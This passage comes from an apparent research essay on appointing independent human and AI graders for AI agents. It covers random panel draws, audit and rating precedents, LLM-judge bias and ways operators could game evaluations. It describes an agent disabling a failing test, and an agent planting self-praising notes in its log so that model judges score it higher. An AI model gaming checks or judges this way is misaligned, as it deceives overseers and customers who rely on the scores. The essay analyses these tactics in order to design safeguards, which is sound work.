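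5. Draw at random within groups of expertise, using a random number that outsiders can check. The groups guarantee that the panel has the skills it needs, and the check stops the organiser from redrawing until it likes the result.
6. Withhold the names until the judges have filed their scores. The operator then can't lobby them, offer them work or study their tastes.
7. Fill any gap from the next place in the draw. If a judge falls ill, nobody gets to pick the substitute.
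8. Log every step, with the time, the reason and the name of whoever decided.
9. Report every completed grading and every withdrawal. An operator then can't bury a low result and try again.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for IVOs but would replace the lottery with an allocation committee whose members serve fixed terms. Evaluators would bid by submitting a work plan, and companies could object only to a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications. A committee can consider each evaluator's past performance, which a lottery ignores, but outsiders can't check a committee's judgement by repeating a calculation. An organiser could use both, with a committee deciding who qualifies for the pool and a lottery filling the seats.

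### An example with twelve judges

Suppose an organiser grades coding agents with a pool of four software engineers, four security testers and four researchers who study agents. Each group has one seat on a panel of three. An operator submits an agent, and the organiser freezes it.

The declarations show that one engineer left a rival eight months ago and that one security tester owns shares in the operator. Both ties are on the published list, so the organiser excludes both judges. The operator also objects to a researcher who gave its previous agent 48 out of 100. A low grade is not a listed ground, so she stays. That leaves three engineers, three testers and four researchers.

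The organiser now numbers the ten judges and publishes a fingerprint of the list that links numbers to names. It announces that the draw will use a random value that a public source will issue at noon the next day. (The American standards agency NIST has run a service that issues a new value every minute.) A published formula combines the noon value with each judge's number to put each group in order. The organiser fixed the list before anyone knew the value, so it couldn't have arranged the outcome. Once the list is public, anyone can repeat the calculation.

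The organiser has to add a long secret password to the list before taking its fingerprint. Without the password, the operator could test all 864 ways to number the judges within their groups in less than a second.

The draw selects judge 2 from the engineers, judge 6 from the testers and judge 9 from the researchers. Judge 9 is the researcher the operator objected to. Judge 6 then withdraws because of a family illness, and judge 4, the next tester in the order, takes the seat. The three judges award scores of 66, 63 and 57, and the organiser publishes the average of 62. It also publishes the judges' names and reasons, the numbered list and its password, and a log of the two exclusions, the rejected objection and the replacement.

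Each engineer and tester in the draw had a one-in-three chance of a seat, and each researcher had a one-in-four chance. If the organiser had ignored the groups and drawn three of the ten judges at random, there would have been a 29% chance of a panel with no security tester.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a draw of this kind to choose the ten voting members of its nominating committee. Donald Eastlake's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2004) describes the method. The organisers publish the list of volunteers in advance, then take their random input from sources they can't control, such as lottery results.

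Evaluators who work inside the company cannot be kept anonymous, because its staff meet them on the first day. The organiser can still freeze the agent before the draw, announce the names as late as possible and require both sides to log their contacts.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best field test of appointing auditors without the operator comes from environmental auditing in Gujarat, India. Factories there that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

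Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen 233 of them followed new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

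Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

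Where factories chose their auditors, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

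Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to close. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

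The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because the factories got all the reforms together. The researchers expected each part to depend on the others. With central payment alone, factories could still choose a lenient auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors would have little reason to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency would still bring them customers. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus for accuracy began. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement came from paying for accuracy.

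More frequent checking seems to have achieved less. In a related experiment, the team roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results showing no significant fall in pollution.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI panels. Many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting false numbers, whereas an AI panel can be too generous even if every judge is honest. Pollution also has a true level that a second visit can measure, while a second panel regrading an agent's open-ended work only adds another opinion. A bonus for matching that opinion would penalize a judge who noticed something the others missed. Bonuses for accuracy make more sense for tasks with an answer key.

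The experiment is better evidence that such a system can run. It used 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, about as many as the few dozen organisations that evaluate AI, although the audit firms were more interchangeable. More firms volunteered for the assigned work than the researchers needed, probably because it paid well. As far as Duflo and colleagues knew in 2013, audited parties hired their own auditors in every market. India's national audit rules now assign registered environmental auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

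### Assigned credit ratings

In 2010, the US Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which credit rating agency gave each new structured product its first rating. The issuer would have had no say in the choice. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress replaced the amendment with section 939F, which told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it considered one necessary or appropriate.

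In their December 2012 study, the SEC's staff proposed a public discussion to compare assignment with other options, rather than recommending assignment. One option was to strengthen an existing programme that gives rating agencies not hired by the issuer enough information to publish their own ratings. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013, and no assignment rule followed.

Critics had argued that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. They also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved and stop checking for themselves. They expected the board to struggle to reward accurate agencies, since defaults can take years to appear, and warned that it might assign an agency that knew little about the product. The SEC was not required to act, and in the face of these objections it did not. No trial had shown assignment failing, and the main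 Gujarat results appeared only after the staff had finished their study.

The objection about guaranteed work also applies to AI panels, because a judge who is sure of the next assignment might skim a long log. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints. Evaluators with serious failures would get no new assignments. Reviewers can check whether the evaluator followed its plan and supported its conclusions, so they don't have to wait for the agent to fail in public.

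The Senate's version would still have let issuers buy more ratings from agencies they chose. An AI operator could similarly commission an evaluation from a friendly grader and advertise it beside the panel's result. The organiser can't forbid this, but it can publish its own results in one place, where customers can see which grade came from judges the operator didn't choose.

### Random assignment and expertise

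Machine-learning conferences have tested how much expertise is lost when reviewers are drawn at random. A large conference uses software to match thousands of papers with reviewers. The software scores how well each reviewer suits each paper, based on the reviewer's own publications and the papers they ask to review, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. A dishonest reviewer can exploit this by asking to review a friend's paper.

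Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020). The organisers set a cap, Q, on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. If s is the suitability score for a pair and p is the chance of assigning that pair, the program chooses the values of p that maximise

the sum of s × p over all pairs, with every p ≤ Q

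while giving each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. It then draws an assignment using those chances. On data from past conferences, a cap of 50% still achieved more than 90% of the highest possible total score.

A suitability score only predicts how good a review will be. Martin Saveski and colleagues (2023) studied actual reviews in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, using data that included 8,450 papers from the 2022 AAAI conference. They found that randomisation reduced review quality only slightly. But they measured quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence, which is a weak substitute for checking whether the reviews were right.

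For an AI panel, capping each judge's chance of selection lets the organiser favour the best-qualified judges without making any of them certain to sit. A panel of three with a cap of 50% needs at least six qualified judges, because their chances have to add up to three. With only four, the average chance is 75%. The loss of expertise could also be greater than at a conference, which has thousands of reviewers to choose from.

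### Requests for expertise in a small field

An operator may ask for a judge with a particular skill, but if it describes the skill narrowly enough, it is in effect choosing the judge. The organiser can check for this by counting how many people in the pool fit the description. It might, for example, refuse to reserve a seat for any skill that fewer than four available judges have.

Even a description that fits several judges can raise the grade. If three of ten judges fit it and are on average 4 points too lenient, reserving one of the panel's three seats for them raises its average grade by about a point. The organiser, not the operator, should therefore write the description.

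Sometimes an agent's work needs a rare specialist to assess it. In the example with twelve judges, the agent might write mathematical proofs that only one engineer can follow. The organiser could have that engineer answer the panel's questions in writing without giving a score. The panel would get the engineer's knowledge, and the engineer's leniency would affect the grade only through the written answers, which the organiser can publish. For larger jobs, Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations work together, or let one hire specialist subcontractors, as long as a single lead organisation remains accountable.

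The shortage of graders is a more serious obstacle. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading developers, finds that there are still few people who can both draw out a model's full abilities and understand a field such as biology.

A small pool of qualified judges does not justify letting the operator choose. If the leniency of four judges has a standard deviation of 5 points, the most lenient is on average 5.1 points too generous, so the operator could still gain a lot by choosing. If only three people qualify, the organiser can seat all three and say so. The operator will know who they are, so it matters more that the organiser wrote the qualifications without the operator's help.

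Random assignment is also wasteful if evaluators spend weeks learning a company's systems and then move on. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. An organiser could assign an evaluator at random for two or three years and prevent either side from extending the term. A longer term saves time but gives the evaluator more opportunity to become friendly with the company's staff, so a second evaluator should re-check some of the work.

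### Security checks as a hidden veto

Operators have good reasons to worry about who sees an unreleased model. A careless evaluator could leak a method for defeating the model's safeguards, and one who works for several developers could carry one company's ideas to another. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can handle sensitive access before they get it. This is sensible, but an operator that runs the check itself can use it to keep evaluators off the panel.

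The operator can exclude a judge without openly rejecting them, by delaying their clearance. For an evaluation that lasts a month, it might clear one judge in six days and take six weeks over another. If the operator knows how lenient each judge is and can block one of the three drawn from the earlier pool of ten, blocking the strictest adds about 1.4 points to the average result. If it can block any number, it can wait for the three most lenient judges and gain the full 5.3 points.

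Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, carry out the checks. It is best to check the whole pool before any agent arrives, because nobody can then reject a judge to suit a particular operator. If the operator knows something the checkers don't, such as a judge's past breach of confidentiality, it can submit the evidence as it would for any other exclusion.

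Limiting what judges can copy also makes it less important who they are. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend safeguards that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, on-site rooms for reading documents and records of every file an evaluator opens. They acknowledge that setting these up takes staff time, which companies may be short of.

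An operator may still refuse to admit a judge who has passed the check. The organiser shouldn't replace the judge, because that would give the operator a veto. It can instead publish that the operator refused access and that the panel could not complete the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that companies can't pass by withholding information.

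### Appeals and second panels

Judges make mistakes, and the operator should be able to have them corrected. If a judge says the agent deleted a file that is still there, the operator can point to the log, and the same judge can revise the grade, so no new panel is needed. Complaints that the panel was too strict are harder to deal with, since any operator with a low grade might make one.

In the earlier worked example, the score from a panel of three has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If a second panel of three different judges grades the agent and the higher score counts, the operator gains 2.9/√π, or about 1.6 points on average. If some of the same judges can serve again, the two scores are more alike and the gain falls to about 1.3 points. The operator gains less under other rules for a second panel.

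| Rule for a second panel of three different judges | Operator's average gain |
|---|---|
| The operator can always request one, and the better result counts | 1.6 |
| The operator can request one, and its result replaces the first | 1.2 |
| The operator can request one, and the organiser averages all six grades | 0.6 |
| The organiser calls one when the first three grades are far apart, and averages all six | 0 |

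In the second and third rows, the operator requests a new panel whenever the first result is below what an average panel would give. An operator that cares only about reaching the pass mark of 65 would appeal after any failure. Under either of the first two rules, this would raise its chance of passing from 4% to about 8%. If the organiser averaged all six grades, the chance would rise only to about 4.4%.

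Operators appeal low grades and accept high ones, so averaging doesn't remove the gain completely. The last rule avoids this problem by leaving the operator out of the decision. Under the model's assumptions, three lenient judges are as likely to disagree widely as three strict ones, so the rule favours neither kind of panel. The organiser could also send a random fifth of all gradings to a second panel, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings.

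Some appeals will allege a procedural error, such as a judge seeing the wrong version of the agent. Such an error can justify regrading from scratch. But operators will look hardest for errors after a low grade, and may keep quiet about those behind a high one. The organiser should check every log for errors before opening the scores, and apply the same standard to later complaints.

Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about findings to a separate panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work. The fund administrator, which assigns the evaluators in their system, would choose this panel and pay it from a protected reserve. Unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record. The organiser of an AI panel should likewise publish both panels' results, so that readers can see how much the grade depended on who gave it.

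### Who watches the appointing body

Keeping the operator out of the appointment gives more power to the appointing body, which writes the qualifications, admits the judges and rules on exclusions. Outsiders can check the draw, but a fair draw from a biased pool still produces biased panels. Suppose the appointing body quietly admitted only the more lenient half of the qualified people. Panels would be about 4 points too generous on average, even though every published draw would pass inspection.

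The pool may also be one-sided without anyone intending it. Miranda Bogen and colleagues, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. If most judges share the developers' assumptions about which failures matter, drawing them at random won't bring in another view. The appointing body can recruit from other fields, publish the reasons for every rejected application and let rejected candidates appeal. It can also ask qualified outsiders to regrade a sample of work to check for a bias the whole pool shares.

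Money can also influence an appointing body. If the body earns a fee for each agent evaluated, it has a reason to keep operators coming back, and a reputation for severe panels could lose it business. Competition makes this worse, because an operator that can't choose its judges could still choose the appointing body with the most generous ones. A single body for each type of evaluation would prevent that, but customers would then have no rival results to compare. Alternatively, several bodies could share one pool of judges and one set of rules, which would give operators little reason to prefer one body over another.

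Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body decide which evaluators qualify and that the fund administrator assign and pay them. The administrator would sit within that body but have its own governance, which would exclude companies and evaluators. A publicly accountable institution would approve the fund's budget, and independent auditors would examine its accounts every year.

India's new audit system concentrates more of these powers in a single designated agency, which, according to Vision IAS, certifies, registers, trains and oversees the environmental auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment doesn't address that criticism, because the agency still decides which auditors are eligible.

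An outside inspector can check an appointing body's rulings by re-deciding a random sample of its exclusions and rejected applications without seeing the original decisions. The appointing body shouldn't choose that inspector, for the same reason that operators shouldn't choose their judges. A legislature, a court or an association of customers could appoint the inspector. The inspector should publish how often its decisions differed from the appointing body's and whether the differences favoured lenient judges.

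## When the graders are AI models

An organiser that grades agents with AI models doesn't have to recruit human graders, and it can have every model in the pool grade the same work. But someone still has to choose the models and their instructions. If the operator being evaluated does this, it has chosen its own panel.

### From an agent's log to a score

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a model judge as a function that takes a question and an answer, placed in a prompt template, and returns a score from 1 to 10. When the judge grades an agent, a record of the agent's actions replaces the answer. A typical grading run has five steps.

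1. Software collects the agent's instructions, its messages, the commands it ran and the files it changed.
2. If the record is too long for the judge, the software shortens it or splits it up.
3. The software puts the record into a prompt with the task, the rubric and the required form of reply.
4. The model writes its reasons and a score. Its settings control, among other things, how much the reply varies from one run to the next.
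5. The software extracts the score, may repeat the process with other models, and combines the results.

The coding agent from the opening section fixed its assigned bug but also switched off a failing test. If step 2 cuts the command that switched off the test, every judge will miss it. If the rubric asks only about the assigned bug, a judge may see the command and ignore it. In both cases, the agent gets a generous grade even if none of the models are biased.

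The choice of model can matter even more. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models score 300 sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. For sets that other models had put together, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 3.50, GPT-5.5 gave 4.92 and Mistral Large 3 gave 6.02.

Irrelevant words in the prompt can also change a verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose the better of two texts. The prompt dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and the researchers then swapped the dates. The swap changed GPT-4o's verdict on 30% of the factual answers and Claude 3 Haiku's on 71% of the creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons for those verdicts, so someone checking for this kind of bias would have to read the prompt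 too.

Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on single answers with similar cues, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful or a statement that the answer had been "carefully revised". Unfavourable cues moved scores more than favourable ones. They did not test agent logs, but an agent writes much of its own log. An operator could instruct it to note there from time to time that it has checked its work carefully, and the judge would read those notes.

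The rule for combining scores can decide whether an agent passes. If three judges give scores of 84, 60 and 54 and the pass mark is 65, the agent passes on the average (66) but fails on the median (60).

### Operators who configure their own judges

Evaluation software commonly leaves all these choices to the user. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool, JudgeArena, makes judges interchangeable and keeps detailed records of each run.

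This freedom suits internal testing. An engineer who wants to know whether today's agent is better than yesterday's needs the same judge both times, and the judge's strictness matters less. If the judge scores both versions 8 points too high, the error cancels out when the engineer compares the scores. The engineer also has no reason to pick a lenient judge, since that would only hide faults the company wants to fix.

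A customer who sees only one published score cannot correct it for the judges' leniency. The operator can also learn far more about model judges than about human ones, because it can run each model on its own agent beforehand. In the earlier worked example, an operator that picked three judges gained up to 5.3 points, depending on how well it knew their leniency. Private test runs bring the gain close to that maximum.

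An operator can also enlarge the pool of possible judges by varying the prompt. Ten models with ten prompts each make 100 judges. If their leniency varied independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most lenient would be about 12.5 points too generous, compared with 7.7 for the most lenient of ten. A model's leniency is probably similar across prompts, so the real gain would be smaller, but trying every combination takes little effort.

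If outsiders will rely on the result, the organiser should fix the grading setup before it accepts an agent. This includes the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings, and the rules for shortening records and combining scores. The organiser can publish a fingerprint of this setup in advance and the full setup after grading, because an operator that had it earlier could revise its agent against the judge until the score stopped rising. The organiser should also regrade a few old records from time to time, because the company that hosts a model may change it without changing its name.

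### Do models favour related work?

Researchers have reported since 2023 that AI models rate their own answers above those of other models. These reports are hard to interpret because a good model's answers may deserve the higher rating.

Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by having different judges compare the same answers. They used four families of open-weight models, each in two sizes, and no model judged its own answers. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The table gives each family's share of support, where 50% means that its answers won as often as they lost.

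| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The small mismatch in the Llama row is due to rounding.) Judges have to be compared with each other because a judge that favors its own model's answers can look fair when viewed alone. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than half of its support, but those answers were the weakest, and the other judges supported them much less.

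The average difference was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on some of the same answers. Changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted the four families equally.

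These are old models, and Chae and colleagues reached a different result with current ones. Each of their ten models chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the choices without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own choices 0.86 points higher than other models' choices, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Most of these differences reflected quality, since models that chose well tended to get high scores from all the judges. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's severity, the models' remaining preference for their own choices was 0.003 points.

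That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly the same score to everything. With them included, the preference was 0.18 points in the main analysis, but a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant preference.

The two studies may be compatible. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could easily predict, and that text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. In the story experiment, every model picked from the same ready-made sentences, so no model had a writing style for a judge to recognise. Agents' logs contain a lot of model-written text, so they are more like the material Awuni and colleagues studied.

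Other recent results are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that models grading medical answers rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but it ran each judging condition only once. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, every judge favoured its own output to some extent, and nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family also showed favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three frontier models as judges and also graded those models' own responses. It found no strong sign that any judge favoured its own family.

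Labels have a clearer effect. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a set was "your own selection", the set scored about 4.9 on average, compared with 4.5 when the prompt credited "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label, and the real author made almost no difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that revealing models' names slightly reduced one measure of bias, so labels may not always have this effect. An organiser can avoid the problem by removing the names of models and companies from the log before grading.

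An operator that is allowed to choose its judge benefits whether or not the family effect is real for current models, because it can pick any model that happens to score its agent generously.

### Nine judges and two votes

An organiser might hope that a large, varied panel of models would cancel out individual errors. That works only if the judges make different mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

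n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if r is 1, they count as one. With r = 0.44,

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 = 1.99

so the nine are worth about two. More judges hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.27 in this case. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of nine independent judges would have one of 1.7 points. At this correlation it is 3.5.

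The figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The correlation of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

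All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

Choosing models from different companies did little to solve the problem. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

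Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many items. But the people's disagreements were more varied, and Kohli estimates that panels drawn from the human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The study didn't test long agent logs, where the correlation could be higher or lower, so an organiser would have to measure it.

Choosing graders at random doesn't remove errors that all of them share. If every model in the pool overlooks disabled tests, any panel drawn from it will too. An organiser can detect this by having people grade a random sample of the same logs, or by planting known faults and counting how many the panel misses.

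### A three-part grade for independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the agent share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent |
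| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, or whoever hosts the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | The provider, but only by inventing records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

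If a company won't disclose what its model shares with the agent, the auditor can score at most 1 on the second scale. The auditor's overall grade is its lowest grade on any scale, because a weakness on any of them can spoil the audit. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 overall if it uses the agent's own model to assess the agent's own account of events.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an agent that checks invoices. The company's internal audit team reviews it with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets a 0. They calculate that the audit would catch and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent had missed in two categories, and none in two others, one of which is an operator rewriting the log.

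The 5.9% figure is calculated from assumed numbers. If 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, the auditor has a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the agent missed. If an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, that 9.9% falls to 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and nobody has measured the true values.

The zero for rewritten logs doesn't depend on those numbers. If the operator can change the log without leaving a trace and the audit has no other evidence, even a perfect auditor will read the changed version.

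A more surprising comparison in the paper also rests on assumed numbers. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the agent's model family catches 8.9% of faults, while an internal team with different technology and secure records catches 51.6%. The apparent conclusion, that technology matters much more than control over the auditor, depends on the assumption that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches. If it reported only 10%, its figure would fall to 8.6% and the order would reverse. The evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits gives good reason to doubt that a team dependent on the operator would report most of what it found.

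Counting only the lowest grade is also questionable. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared ways of combining the scales across all 64 possible sets of grades, still using their assumed numbers. Averaging gave too much credit to 92% of the sets, and taking the minimum gave too much to 27%. But the minimum ranks some audits wrongly. The internal team with different technology has an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an audit with a 2 on every scale, which catches 45.8% in the worst case. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

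The control scale combines who appoints the grader with who pays it, so it can't classify a grader that an organiser draws at random but the operator pays. An organiser could report appointment and payment separately. The scheme's main practical use is to stop people from using "independent" to mean just one of these properties. For example, an operator might advertise that a competitor's model graded its agent without disclosing that the operator wrote the prompt and supplied the log.

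### A conflict rule for model families

A natural conflict rule for model judges is to exclude every model from the operator's own family. The four tests for excluding human judges also apply to this rule. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, drops any judge from the same company as the model under test. Excluding these judges made no measurable difference to its results. The paper takes this as evidence that a mix of companies already protects the panel, but there may also have been little bias to remove.

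The independence rule has to cover the model inside the agent as well as any model the operator makes. A small company may build its coding agent on a model licensed from a large developer, and a judge from the same model family could share the agent's blind spots.

Excluding judges weakens a panel of AI models very little. If two of nine judges belong to the agent's model family and the correlation between judges stays at 0.44, removing those two lowers the effective number of votes from 1.99 to 1.92.

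In frontier AI, most of the remaining judges will come from the operator's rivals. An organiser would exclude a rival's employee. A model has no salary or shares, but its maker has a financial interest in the result and could train or instruct the model to mark competitors down. If the organiser excluded every rival's models too, it might have no capable judges left. It can instead take away the rival's control by running a fixed version of the model with its own prompt, and by removing anything from the log that identifies the operator. Models with downloadable weights are safest, because the organiser can run them on its own computers and the maker can't change them. For hosted models, the organiser can limit each company to one seat on the panel and check the models' grades against human grades.

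The rule creates another problem when the organiser compares several developers' agents. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submit equally good agents, and the organiser judges each agent using only the other two companies' models. If the judges were as severe as Chae and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be, Anthropic's agent would score 4.57, Google's 4.21 and OpenAI's 3.86. Anthropic's agent would win because Claude, the strictest judge, didn't grade it. The organiser can prevent this by using one panel for all the agents, with no judges from any of the three companies. If that leaves too few judges, it can have every judge grade a common set of work from other developers, then correct for the differences in severity.

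A judge may also have a tie to an agent through training. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied this by training small "student" models on generated text and having related judges evaluate them. Its favouritism score averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, and 19.3% when the text came from a model that had inherited the judge's habits through training. The score was 8.9% when the writer and the judge were different models in the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a family. Training on another model's output can therefore create a closer tie than a shared brand, and a rule based only on company names would not cover it.

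The organiser can require makers and operators to declare when they have deliberately trained a model on another's output, and exclude a judge if either it or the agent was deliberately trained on the other's output. Ghanem and Al-Bander's principle that undisclosed ties count as ties would strengthen the rule, but an organiser that applied it strictly might have no judges left, because few makers publish full details of their training data. Text by popular models is also common on the internet, so almost every recent model has probably been trained on some of its rivals' output.

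Where declarations are missing, the organiser can measure favouritism directly, as Awuni and colleagues did. It would give every judge the same logs from many operators and check whether any judge is more generous to a particular operator than the other judges are, after allowing for that judge's general severity. A judge whose extra generosity exceeded a preset limit would not grade that operator. Operators couldn't use this rule to remove only strict judges, provided that the organiser tests the whole pool and also excludes judges who are unusually harsh to an operator.

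If too few models pass, the organiser can have a fixed program check whether the agent left every test switched on, and have people grade the parts that need judgement.

### Agents that name their own validators

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for recording evaluations of AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It proposes three public registers, which hold agents' identities, clients' feedback, and checks by "validators". A validator is a grader in the sense used here, and may be a person's account, an AI agent or a program.

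The original August 2025 text of ERC-8004 required a validation request to name the validator but didn't restrict who could send it. The later text on Ethereum's standards site requires the request to come from the agent's owner or an operator acting for the owner, as does *erc8004 0.4.1*, a software library for the standard. Only the named validator can respond, with a score from 0 to 100. The restriction on who can send requests presumably stops strangers from opening them about other people's agents, but it also gives the evaluated party the sole power to choose its grader. A customer who wants a stricter validator can't put a request for one on the record.

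The ERC-8004 contract doesn't stop owners from validating their own agents, according to QuickNode's guide *Become an ERC-8004 validator*. QuickNode, which runs an explorer for ERC-8004 records, says such cases are trivial to detect and that no service that collects the scores would give them positive weight. That is true if the owner uses the same account for both roles, but an owner who opens a second account or asks a friend would be much harder to catch.

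Readers of the record can restrict an agent's average score to validators they trust, and should put little confidence in the unfiltered average. They can also list all of an agent's requests, including those that never got a response, which exposes an operator that asked five validators and advertises the best answer. QuickNode's *Validators* describes how to list every request sent to one validator, so a reader can see whether it ever gives low scores. The later text lets a validator respond more than once to a request, while QuickNode describes a contract that accepts only one response. Readers should therefore check the contract in use and look through the history for earlier scores.

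An operator can still avoid leaving a trail by testing its agent privately before sending a request, or by registering the same software under a new identity after a bad score.

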